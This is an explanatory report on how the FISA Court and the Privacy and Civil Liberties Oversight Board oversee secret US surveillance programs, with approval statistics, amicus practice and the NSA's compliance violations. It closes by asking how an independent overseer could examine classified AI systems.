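# The FISA Court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: independent oversight of secret programs, and what it implies for classified AI

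## Why secret programs were given independent overseers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board) are United States government bodies that check intelligence agencies and have access to classified information. The FISA Court consists of sitting federal judges who rule on surveillance requests, mostly in closed session and with only the government present. It is named after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. The Board is a five-seat federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. It can report its findings and advise the President and Congress, but it cannot refuse a surveillance request as the court can.

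Congress created the FISA Court and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board because the usual ways of catching government wrongdoing fail when the public isn't allowed to know what the government is doing. How these methods fail depends on details of the secrecy system.

### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classified information is information that an authorized official has declared secret on national-security grounds. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power may classify information. They must judge that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage," Secret if it is "serious damage," and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally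 grave damage."

The same order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, but the executive branch enforces that ban itself. Only people who already hold the information lawfully can challenge its classification under the order's procedure. Their appeals go to a panel of officials from six offices, including the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, and the President can change the panel's decisions. Under the order, officials must also leave information unclassified when they seriously doubt the need for secrecy, but this rule creates no right that a court could enforce.

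A person must meet three conditions to read a classified document. First, an agency must grant a security clearance, which is a finding that the person is eligible. Under the White House's *Access to Classified Information*, a separate executive order, this finding follows a background investigation. Second, the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Third, the person's official work must require that particular information, a condition called need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not open every Top Secret file, and an agency can still dispute whether an overseer with a full set of clearances needs the information. For the most sensitive "special access programs", an agency head may admit only the director from the office that supervises the whole classification system.

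How far Congress may restrict the President's control over classified information is unsettled. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed the question, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The Court has repeatedly remarked, without having had to decide the point, that the President's control comes primarily from the Constitution and would exist without any act of Congress. When Congress creates an overseer, the executive can therefore contest the legal basis for the overseer's access.

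### What secrecy does to the usual checks

Newspapers depend on sources to report on secret programs, but an official who talks about classified work risks his job and possibly prosecution. Victims can't sue if they don't know that the government has done something to them. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the final report of the Senate's Church Committee, explained this second problem by comparing secret surveillance with older abuses, such as the prosecution of war critics in the First World War and the internment of 120,000 Japanese-Americans in the Second. The victims of those abuses could at least fight them in court, because the government had acted openly. The target of a covert program may never suspect that the government is behind his misfortunes.

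Secrecy can leave a program's legality unsettled for decades. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had run programs involving American citizens since the 1940s. The Church Committee noted in its volume on the agency that nobody had ever challenged these programs in court. As a result, no judge had ruled on whether they required a warrant.

Secrecy also removes the opponent. In a criminal trial the defense can find out how the police gathered their evidence and argue that they broke the law in doing so. Nobody plays that part when an agency asks in secret for permission to listen to someone who must not learn of it. The political opposition is hardly better placed, since most members of a legislature cannot object to a program of which they have never heard. (Congress in those years seldom even asked what the intelligence agencies did with the money it voted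 them, on the committee's account.)

### The Church Committee and the FISA Court

The programs hidden by this secrecy were large. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973 and built an index of almost one and a half million names from them. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. FBI headquarters held over 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972 alone, and at one point kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The Bureau investigated the NAACP for Communist connections for more than twenty-five years, although a report from the first year had described the group as steering clear of them.

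The committee attributed all this more to drift than to malice. Programs began with a narrow aim, such as catching spies or preventing bombings, and then widened, because collection created a demand for more collection and no outsider could stop them. The committee also faulted the constitutional checks. The executive had set no clear limits, Congress had not supervised the programs, and most of the questions had never reached a court. When one did, the judges had been "reluctant to grapple with them".

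A 1972 Supreme Court decision, known as the *Keith* case, had given Congress a second reason to act by suggesting that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, might require a judge's warrant even in national-security investigations. The Federal Judicial Center's official history, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, treats FISA as a response to both the committee and the case. The Act also helped the agencies by giving them a lawful way to conduct wiretaps that officials, unsure of the law, might otherwise have avoided.

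The FISA court has eleven judges, up from seven when it was created. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the Chief Justice picks them from serving district judges in at least seven judicial circuits. Each may serve only one term, of up to seven years. A judge who denies an application must give every reason in writing, and the government may not take the same application to another judge on the court. It may appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (the Court of Review), which has three judges, also chosen by the Chief Justice, and from there to the Supreme Court. The Court of Review had no occasion to meet until 2002.

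Proceedings are normally *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only the government's side. Congress has since added partial substitutes for an opposing party. When a request raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint an *amicus*, a cleared outside lawyer or expert, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The amicus may address only the issues the court identifies. For individual applications aimed at an American, the presiding judge must also assign one or more attorneys to look for weaknesses in the government's evidence.

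### The 9/11 Commission and the Board

The Board came out of a different crisis, the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government then acquired broad new powers against terrorism, and the commission that investigated the attacks thought this shift called for stronger checks. Its July 2004 report recommended a board within the executive branch to watch over the government's commitment to civil liberties. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that Congress established the Board that same year. Congress first placed it in the President's office, and a 2007 law made it an independent agency.

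The President appoints the Board's five members, and the Senate must confirm them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and each serves a six-year term. The Board needs a quorum of three to act officially. Its members review counterterrorism policies and practices, advise on new ones, testify when Congress asks, and report at least twice a year, in public as far as classification allows. The statute gives them access to agency records, including classified ones. They cannot stop a program or issue subpoenas themselves, so the Board must ask the Attorney General to subpoena a witness or company outside the executive branch. The members' positions are also insecure. President Trump's administration dismissed the three Democratic members in January 2025, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported, and the Board lost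 its quorum.

Besides having different powers, the two overseers are independent of the executive in different ways. The Chief Justice appoints the FISA Court's judges, who rule on what the executive brings to them. The Board's members can choose what to examine, but they are appointed by the President, whose agencies they examine.

### Individual orders and Section 702

Most of the FISA Court's work concerns two kinds of surveillance. The older kind resembles an ordinary wiretap warrant, with each order covering one target. A federal officer, with the Attorney General's approval, submits an application that describes the target, the communications sought and the length of the surveillance. The application also includes a sworn statement of the facts and "minimization" rules, which limit what the agency may do with information about Americans. The judge must then find probable cause, meaning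 a reasonable basis in the facts, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone, account or place in question.

The other kind of approval covers many targets at once. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without asking a judge to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a package called a certification, which contains the procedures for choosing targets, handling the collected messages and searching them afterwards. The court either approves the package or orders the government to fix it. After approval, the agencies pick the targets themselves and direct communications companies to help. They had 349,823 targets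 in 2025, up from about 246,000 in 2022, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance*, an explainer on an American public radio site.

Section 702 bars agencies from targeting Americans, but they still collect Americans' messages with foreign targets. If an engineer in Ohio exchanges emails with a supplier in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted, both sides of their correspondence go into the database. An FBI analyst may later search for the engineer's name or address and read the results. This search, called a US-person query, requires no individual court order. Intelligence officials defend such queries as a quick way to identify, for example, the victim of a foreign hacking attack. Critics answer that the government ends up reading an American's messages without ever having shown a judge a reason to.

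Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Collection continues because the law keeps existing court orders in force for their full year, and the FISA Court issued a new one in March. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that, as of late October, the government had still not published the March ruling.

### Three kinds of deference

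The usual criticism of overseers of secret programs is that they defer to the executive, accepting its judgment without testing it independently. Some deference is unavoidable, and even sensible, because judges can't gather intelligence themselves. But the criticism combines three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

An overseer defers on facts when it takes the agency's account of events as accurate and complete. FISA's design encourages this, since the judge reads a sworn statement that no opposing party has seen. A high approval rate does not prove that judges defer, because careful lawyers may bring only strong applications. Comparing the applications with the agency's underlying files would provide better evidence. If the comparison revealed errors or omissions that the judges had missed, it would show that they had relied on the agency's account. It would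 also help to know whether the overseer discovered violations itself or the agency reported them.

Deference on danger means accepting an agency's predictions, such as that disclosure would expose a source or that a pause would let an attack through. The classification system rests on similar judgments by the officials who run the programs. The Board's founding statute put the same deference into law by allowing the Director of National Intelligence to withhold information from the Board to protect national security. To find this deference in practice, one would look for cases in which an overseer found a program defective but let it continue because the agency warned of the consequences, and then check whether the overseer had demanded any support for the warning. It is much harder to establish whether the warning was true, since the program usually continues and nobody sees what would have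 happened without it.

An overseer has the least excuse for deferring to the government on what the law means, because interpreting statutes is a judge's job and requires no secret knowledge of the enemy. This deference is also the easiest for outsiders to detect, if they can see the reasoning. The best-known test is the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the FISA Court had approved on the government's reading of the statute. The Board concluded that this reading did not fit the text, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes. The case shows that a secret court can approve a reading that fails once other people can argue against it, though one case cannot show that the FISA Court habitually defers on questions of law.

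### The question for classified AI

Artificial intelligence has begun to come under the same secrecy. On June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order provides for no reviewer outside the executive branch.

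Have the FISA Court and the Board tested what the executive told them, or mostly taken it on trust? Could an AI overseer, an independent public body that examines advanced AI systems and the people who build or use them, do better when the details of the systems' development, testing or use are legally secret?

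## How the FISA Court decides, and how often it refuses

The FISA Court does most of its work on an application before the government formally files it. Lawyers for the court and the Justice Department discuss problems over a secure telephone line, and the government often revises or drops a weak request at that stage. As a result, the court can change a large share of the applications it receives even if it refuses almost none.

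### From the FBI's draft to the judge's order

Suppose the FBI wants to tap the phone of a man it believes to be working for a foreign intelligence service. Its agents draft an account of the facts, and lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division review it and build an application around it. A senior national-security official must also state in writing that the FBI is after foreign intelligence, that obtaining it is a significant purpose of the wiretap, and that ordinary investigation could not reasonably produce it. (FISA calls this statement a "certification", but it has nothing to do with the yearly Section 702 package of the same name.)

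The court sees the application before these officials sign it. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Except in emergencies, the government submits a nearly final but unsigned "proposed application" at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reads it, often telephones the Justice Department for more facts, and writes an analysis for the judge, noting any weaknesses. The lawyer may suggest, for instance, that the judge approve the surveillance for a shorter time or require reports on how the agency carries it out.

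The court's eleven judges take turns on duty in Washington, a week at a time, and the duty judge handles most applications. The judge reads the draft application and a staff lawyer's analysis, then forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes it on to the government. The Justice Department can then add facts, ask for less, request a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. A hearing includes at least the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency. No one represents the target. The judge then rules on the signed application, sometimes adding a supplemental order with further conditions.

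The court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, so when the government asks to renew the wiretap, the next judge can read what worried the last one. This matters because no opposing lawyer will bring up old problems.

The judge tests some parts of the application harder than others. The claims that the man is a foreign agent and uses the phone must meet the probable-cause standard. Congress set a much weaker test for the senior official's statement that the wiretap would produce foreign intelligence and that no gentler method would do. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, if the target is an American, the judge asks only whether the statement is "clearly erroneous" in light of the reasons the official gave for it. If the target is a foreigner, the application merely has to contain the statement.

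Even when deciding probable cause, the judge relies on the agency's sworn account, not its files, and some of these accounts have turned out to be false or incomplete. An application can still fail the test, as one did in January 2025, when the court refused to let the FBI use a surveillance technique that remains classified. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), the application raised new legal issues, and the court appointed an amicus to address them. The court then found that the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or accounts the FBI wanted to monitor.

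### How the court reviews a year of Section 702 surveillance

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that individual orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people in 2025. Section 702 had nearly 350,000 targets that year. The court's eleven part-time judges could not examine that many people individually, so the court examines the agencies' rules for choosing targets. An NSA analyst must write down a reason for each target, and Justice Department lawyers check the choices afterwards.

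The yearly review in 2025 began on January 17, when the Justice Department filed three certifications. They covered international terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments (ODNI, 2025). According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), each certification came with targeting procedures for the NSA and the FBI, the two agencies that collect the messages, and with rules for four agencies on keeping, sharing and searching them. The Director of National Intelligence and a Justice Department official acting for the Attorney General had sworn to the certifications, and the agency heads had added affidavits.

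The judge first checked that the packages contained everything the statute requires. He then had to decide whether the targeting procedures were reasonably designed to reach only people believed to be abroad, whether the other rules protected Americans' information as FISA requires, and whether the whole arrangement satisfied the Fourth Amendment. He also considered how well the agencies had followed their rules.

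In much of this review, the court looks for changes. The same judge had approved the previous year's certifications, and because the targeting procedures had not changed since he last approved them in September 2024, he approved them again in a single paragraph. This is a sensible way to handle a long document that arrives every year, but a mistake that the court misses once will probably survive the next review too.

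Four days after the filing, the judge appointed two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo. He asked them how the government's broad reading of a provision that Congress had added in 2024 would affect the rules for the three certifications. The provision extended the definition of foreign intelligence to the international trade in opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths. The amici had three weeks to write their brief. The government answered nine days later, and the judge approved everything on March 18, the last day the statute allowed.

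The court was stricter about a fourth certification, on the drug trade. Under the other three, the government mostly sought information about foreign powers and their agents. The drug certification let the NSA target any foreigner abroad whom it expected to have or communicate information about the drug trade, even one with no link to a foreign power. The judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would contain no foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans.

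The judge held that the NSA and the CIA had to meet FISA's stricter standard for information about Americans when they searched for Americans or passed on information about them, and that their rules didn't ensure this. Under FISA, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against drug trafficking, but information about an American must be "necessary" to that ability. If a dealer overseas writes to a buyer in Detroit, their whole correspondence may relate to trafficking, but the buyer's name qualifies only if the government needs it to protect the country.

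He refused to approve those rules on February 20, 2025. The agencies rewrote them, and the court approved the new version in April, according to ODNI (2025), which stressed that the original objection rested on narrow grounds. The statute encourages such revisions. When the court finds a defect in a certification, it orders the government either to fix the problem within 30 days or to stop, and the government chooses which. A refusal therefore tends to lead to approval of a slightly different version.

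### Three refusals or none

Writers about the court commonly report about 33,900 approvals and 11 refusals from 1979 through 2012, or roughly one refusal for every 3,100 applications. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 18,742 approvals and four refusals through 2004. It also lists fewer than 200 modified applications, nearly all of them in 2003 and 2004. These totals are secondhand, so the exact figures may be off, but the approval rate was certainly very high.

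In his letter to the senators, Walton did not dispute that, but he objected that the Attorney General's yearly statistics covered only final applications on which the court had acted. If a judge balked at a draft, the statistics showed an approval when the Justice Department rewrote it and omitted the case when the department gave up.

The court had therefore begun to keep its own count. From July through September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in the information the government supplied or the powers the government received in 24.4 percent of matters. The count excluded corrections of typing errors. Walton believed these three months were typical, although he admitted that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be "a judgment call."

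The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish yearly figures on the court's decisions. The office counts signed applications as well as drafts that the government abandoned after learning that the court would not approve them, and it records each of those drafts as a denial. An order counts as modified if, for example, the judge shortened the surveillance, changed the description of a target or demanded an extra report. If a judge approves some targets or methods but not others, the office lists the result separately as a partial denial.

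The table below covers proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The 2024 figures are sums from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts and exclude one application still pending at year's end. For 2025, the Department of Justice printed the office's figures alongside its own.

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
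| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 307 | 257 |

In 2024 the court changed or cut back 79 of 307 requests, or 26 percent, close to Walton's figure from eleven years earlier. In 2025 it changed, cut back or refused 100 of 257, or 39 percent.

The department's own count for 2025 makes the same docket look very different. The department filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified the orders in eight, or 3 percent. The three full denials are missing from this count, presumably because the government never turned those drafts into final applications, which would account for the difference between 257 and 254. Most of the modifications are missing because the government had already accepted them by the time it filed. Using the same letter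 to Congress, a critic can thus report that the court refused nothing in 2025, and a defender can report that it interfered with two requests in five.

It isn't clear why the share of altered requests rose so much in one year. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent them weaker drafts. The number of applications also fell by about a sixth, so the mix of cases may have changed. The 2013 figure isn't strictly comparable with the later ones, because Walton's count included cases in which the government only added facts, while the Administrative Office counts an application as modified only if the order itself changed. The 2025 figure might well be higher than 39 percent by Walton's method.

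The counts for Section 702 are too small to support firm conclusions. The court ruled on three certifications in 2024 and modified the order in each case. The Justice Department at first told the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that the number of certifications submitted that year was classified. The department had reversed that position by June 2025, and the office then removed the redactions, according to its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

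No version of these statistics can show how many applications the government never drafted. An FBI agent may drop an idea because he expects the Justice Department's lawyers to object, and the lawyers may object because they know what the judges will say. This could be the court's largest effect on surveillance, or it could be negligible. The statistics also show little about the size of the changes. An order that requires one more report counts as modified, and so does one that cuts the surveillance from three months to one. Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology publication, in 2013 that the new figures were "practically useless" without some idea of what kind of pushback they represented, and he doubted the pushback was very forceful. The Administrative Office has since listed the kinds of change it counts, but it doesn't publish the number of each.

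### The "rubber stamp" charge

Critics have cited the approval rate in calling the court a "rubber stamp" for the agencies. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributes the charge to House Republicans in particular, so it no longer comes only from civil-liberties groups.

Judges defend the court by pointing to how often they require changes to applications. James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021 and presided over it at the end of his term, estimated at a privacy conference in March 2026 that judges require changes to about one application in five (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). That agrees with the 2024 figures for modified orders. He said judges ask, for example, how the FBI knows that the target, and not his wife, will be using the computer, and whether a suspicious contact could have been innocent.

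In his letters, Walton compared the FISA Court's approval rate with the rate for ordinary criminal wiretaps, which judges also approve after hearing only the government. From 2008 through 2012, judges turned down five of 13,593 wiretap requests, or about one in 2,700. Walton wrote that this approval rate was higher than the FISA Court's. It is slightly lower if the FISA Court's rate is calculated from the commonly quoted totals since 1979, but both sides have too few refusals for the difference to mean anything. Anyone who calls the FISA Court a rubber stamp because of its approval rate would have to say the same of the judges who handle criminal wiretaps.

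In the *Stanford Law Review Online* in 2014, Conor Clarke gave a more general reason to distrust the approval rate. When only one side appears in court and chooses which cases to bring, it should win nearly all of them. The Justice Department deals with the same court every week and learns what its judges will accept. It brings only strong applications if they are strict and adds weaker ones if they are lax, so it wins about 99 percent of the time either way. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the court is strict or lax.

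The comparison with criminal wiretaps also offers limited reassurance, because a FISA judge's mistake is far less likely to come to light, even if both kinds of judge approve requests at the same rate. After an ordinary wiretap ends, the law normally requires that the people named in the order be notified, and a defendant can ask a court to throw out the evidence. A judge who approves a bad request can therefore expect that somebody may challenge it later. The target of a FISA order usually never learns of it unless the government uses the results against him in a legal proceeding.

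Some critics worry more about the court's closeness to the government than about its approval rate. Until 2009 the court had its offices in the Justice Department's headquarters. Walton wrote that his legal staff spoke with government lawyers every day and met them from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that this could lead to accusations that the court worked "hand in glove" with the people it was supposed to check. But the court also uses these conversations to get applications changed. A judge who refused all informal contact would probably deny more applications, but the resulting surveillance might be much the same.

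The modification figures show that judges don't simply sign whatever the government submits. They read the applications and often find the stated facts insufficient or the requested powers too broad. This review doesn't establish, however, whether those facts are true. A judge can ask why the FBI thinks the target uses a certain computer, but not about a document in the FBI's files that he doesn't know exists.

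### The amicus

Before 2015 the court had no regular way to hear arguments against the government's applications. Walton told the senators that FISA gave the court no mechanism for inviting outside views and required ex parte proceedings. Outsiders occasionally came before the court anyway. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the release of court records in 2007, and Google and Microsoft asked in 2013 for permission to publish the number of orders they received. These requests concerned secrecy rather than whether the court should approve surveillance.

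The USA FREEDOM Act created the role of amicus. The court keeps a list of eligible lawyers and experts, and may call on one even when no new question of law requires it. An amicus may see the application or certification, earlier rulings and any other material the court considers relevant. An amicus needs a clearance to see classified material, and the statute allows access only as far as national security permits. The judge therefore decides what the amicus may argue about and largely decides what the amicus may read.

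Amicus appointments are rare. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven in 2024, shared among five people. The FISA Court received 352 applications that year, not counting certifications, so an amicus took part in at most one in fifty. A low figure is expected because most applications raise no new legal question. The court never decided in 2024 that a case qualified for an amicus but that appointing one would be inappropriate. It can also avoid an appointment informally by warning the government that a draft may call for an amicus, which lets the government withdraw the draft or revise it to remove the legal question. The Administrative Office looks for such cases and found none in 2024.

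The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, passed in April 2024, now requires the court to appoint an amicus for every Section 702 certification, unless it finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The court must rule in such cases within 60 days of the filing. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Congress that the Act had also made matters worse by limiting the issues amici may address and tilting their selection towards former government officials.

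An amicus also differs from a defense lawyer, who must look for the best argument against the prosecution even if he thinks his client is guilty. Jeffress and Mayo, who reviewed the three certifications of 2025, told the court that they saw no statutory problem in the government's latest revisions. They may well have been right, and a judge presumably trusts an adviser more if the adviser doesn't object to everything, but nobody was obliged to argue the contrary.

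Amici have sometimes received credit for changing the outcome, most notably over the vetting of travelers. The 2024 law requires that agencies be able to search Section 702 data for information on any foreigner applying to come to the United States. A search for a visa applicant may turn up messages he exchanged with an American. In July 2024 the court appointed amici and asked them, among other things, whether the NSA's rules for these searches were lawful. ODNI (2025) reported that the court upheld the rules in September.

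The following January the government submitted tighter rules anyway. Under the old rules, a senior NSA official could pass on information about an American from a vetting search if he reasonably believed that it contained significant foreign intelligence. Under the new ones, the information must also be necessary to protect against international terrorism or drug trafficking. Separate exceptions remain, such as those for evidence of a crime or an imminent threat to life. The new rules limit what the NSA may share but don't reduce the number of searches.

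*A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, credits an amicus with these limits, saying the amicus had drawn the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's attention to the risk of exposing Americans' identities. That may be right, and the order of events fits. But the court treated the tighter rule as a revision by the government, and it had already approved the looser one after hearing from amici. The practical effect has been small so far. The NSA told the court that it had not yet passed on any American's information under the provision.

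The post argues that the limits may go too far. If intelligence files show that a traveler has ties to an American drug smuggler, it's not obvious that the limits should keep the smuggler's name from border officials. An amicus who argues for privacy can misjudge the balance, as the agencies can.

### Companies that fought back

Companies have been the most determined opponents in the court's history. A company that receives an order to hand over its customers' messages knows about the surveillance, has lawyers, and can refuse to obey.

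In 2007, Yahoo refused government directives to assist with surveillance under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that Congress had just passed. The government asked the FISA Court to compel Yahoo to comply, and both sides filed briefs. According to Walton, this was the only time up to 2013 that the court had heard a private party contest the substance of a government directive. Yahoo lost in April 2008 and lost again in the Court of Review later that year.

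The appeal decision, *In re Directives*, shows the limits of what an opponent can do when the facts are secret. Yahoo had raised the danger to Americans whose messages the government would collect by accident. The government assured the Court of Review that it kept no database of such messages from Americans who were not targets, and the court saw no evidence to the contrary. Yahoo could argue about the Constitution as well as the government could, but it could hardly supply such evidence without access to the agencies' computers.

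The public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved. By then the government had been using Section 702 for five years. Walton reported that no company had used its statutory right to challenge a Section 702 directive, and that no recipient of a FISA order for business records had challenged one either. Those recipients included the phone companies that were handing over their customers' calling records in bulk. The right to object protects customers only if a company thinks objecting is worth the trouble and expense, and customers can't press the company to object because they don't know about the order.

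A second company, whose name remains secret, won its challenge. The FISA Court ruled in 2022 that it was not the kind of "electronic communication service provider" that Section 702 requires to help, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the ruling put some important intermediaries out of the government's reach. The case is the clearest example of an opponent persuading the secret courts to interpret the law against the government.

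At the government's request, Congress undid this victory in the 2024 law by widening the definition of a service provider. The new wording is broad, and opponents warned that it could force many kinds of small businesses to assist with surveillance. Goitein calls it a "radical expansion". The Justice Department assured the Board that it applies the definition only to the services that the court's ruling had excluded. That may be true, but it is again only the executive's assurance, and the text of the statute would permit more.

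Still, the outcome was better in one way than a quiet ruling in the government's favor, because the company's win forced the executive to go to Congress. Members who knew little of the secret case could at least argue in public about the new definition. If nobody had objected, the government's reading would have become the practice.

### Who can appeal

The Court of Review had no cases until 2002 because the government is the only party to an individual application and has no reason to appeal when it wins. The target would have a reason, but doesn't know that the case exists. The government can therefore appeal a wrongful refusal to the Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court, but normally no one appeals a wrongful approval.

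In the Court of Review's first case, the government appealed conditions that the FISA Court had put on its surveillance, and won. The Court of Review accepted briefs from the ACLU and an association of defense lawyers, but neither group could have brought the appeal.

Companies are the main exception. Under Section 702, either the company or the government may appeal a ruling on whether the company must obey a directive. The USA FREEDOM Act also allows the FISA Court to send a legal question to the Court of Review if it thinks the answer is important enough. An amicus has no right to appeal, so if an amicus argues that a certification is unlawful and the judge approves it anyway, a higher court will consider the question only if that same judge sends it there.

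Outsiders have tried to gain a role in the court's proceedings by asking to read its opinions, though a right to read an opinion would not include a right to appeal it. In one case, available on FindLaw, the Court of Review held that people denied access to redacted passages had suffered enough of an injury to bring a claim. It left open whether the FISA Court had the power to hear that claim.

The phone-records program shows the harm this one-sidedness can do. The FISA Court approved the bulk collection repeatedly, and no one in a position to appeal wanted to. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court rejected the government's reading of the statute, in a lawsuit the plaintiffs could bring only because they had learned of the program from a leak.

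## How violations reach the court, and what it does about them

The FISA Court has no investigators. It can't send anyone to examine a database at the NSA or read the record of searches at an FBI field office, so it usually learns of violations from the government's own reports. *FISA Violations*, a paper on the court's compliance rulings, cites critics of the surveillance who object that the judges can't independently check what agencies do. Walton acknowledged this in 2013, telling the *Washington Post* that the court lacked the capacity to investigate noncompliance.

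### The reporting chain

The court's Rule 13 requires the government to correct the record immediately, in writing, if it discovers that it has misstated or left out a material fact. If it discovers that an agency has gone beyond what the court authorized, it must report that too and explain what it will do with any information the agency should not have.

Suppose an FBI analyst searches Section 702 data for his landlord's name. The search leaves an entry in a log. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division visit field offices and check samples of these entries, and a lawyer may ask the analyst what foreign intelligence he expected to find. If he has no good answer, the department reports the search to the court. The court does not learn of the search through this process if the sample misses the entry or the lawyer accepts a poor excuse.

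A violation can also go unreported because nobody recognizes it. The engineers who build a surveillance system may never have read the court's order, and the lawyers who know the order may not understand how the system works.

### The phone-record searches

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records began under the court's orders in May 2006. The records showed who had called whom, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only with a number for which they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a terrorist connection.

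On January 15, 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule from the start. Every day, the NSA automatically compared the incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard. Justice Department lawyers had learned of the problem at an NSA briefing six days earlier.

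Judge Walton responded with an order that asked who in the executive branch had known and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). In its reply, the government admitted that it had described the alert list inaccurately but asked him to leave the program's authorization unchanged (U.S. Government, 2009).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* of March 2, 2009, traces the false description to a draft from August 2006. An NSA lawyer wrote that every number on the list met the standard, and asked colleagues to check that everything he said was true. Nobody corrected him, and the agency repeated the description in every later report. The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. It also suggested that some employees thought the restriction covered only "archived" records, an interpretation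 that Walton said "strains credulity".

The alert list was one of several problems. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked, without realizing they were searching those records. After the NSA changed its software to prevent this, two analysts ran searches with another 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, while Walton was considering the case, the agency found a second automated tool that had been making forbidden searches since 2006. He concluded that the NSA had violated the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

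Walton also questioned the program's value. The NSA called it vital and pointed to 275 reports it had sent to the FBI, but as examples of results it cited three preliminary investigations. He wrote that merely opening an investigation did not seem particularly significant, and that after nearly three years the government should be able to show what the program had achieved.

Even so, he let the collection continue, citing the government's repeated statements that it was vital to national security. But the NSA could no longer search the records freely. It needed the court's permission for each intelligence search, except to counter an imminent threat to life, when it had to notify the court by the end of the next business day. This is the clearest case in the court's published record of a judge deferring to the government about danger. He doubted the evidence for the program's value and had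 lost confidence in the people running it, but still wouldn't risk ending it.

The restrictions lasted about six months. The NSA reported more violations in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases. The court restored the agency's power to choose search terms in early September, after a full technical review. The NSA reported further mishandling of the data that same month (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

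### Domestic messages in upstream collection

The NSA obtains some Section 702 messages by intercepting internet traffic in transit, a method called "upstream" collection. Until 2017, it searched this traffic for messages to or from a target and for messages that only mentioned a target's email address or other identifier, a practice known as "about" collection. When the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008, it understood that the NSA was picking out individual messages.

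In a letter of May 2, 2011, the Justice Department disclosed that the NSA was often acquiring emails in bundles. If someone in the United States opened an inbox and one of the emails displayed mentioned a target's address, the NSA might acquire everything loaded with it. The agency had been collecting such bundles since before the 2008 approval.

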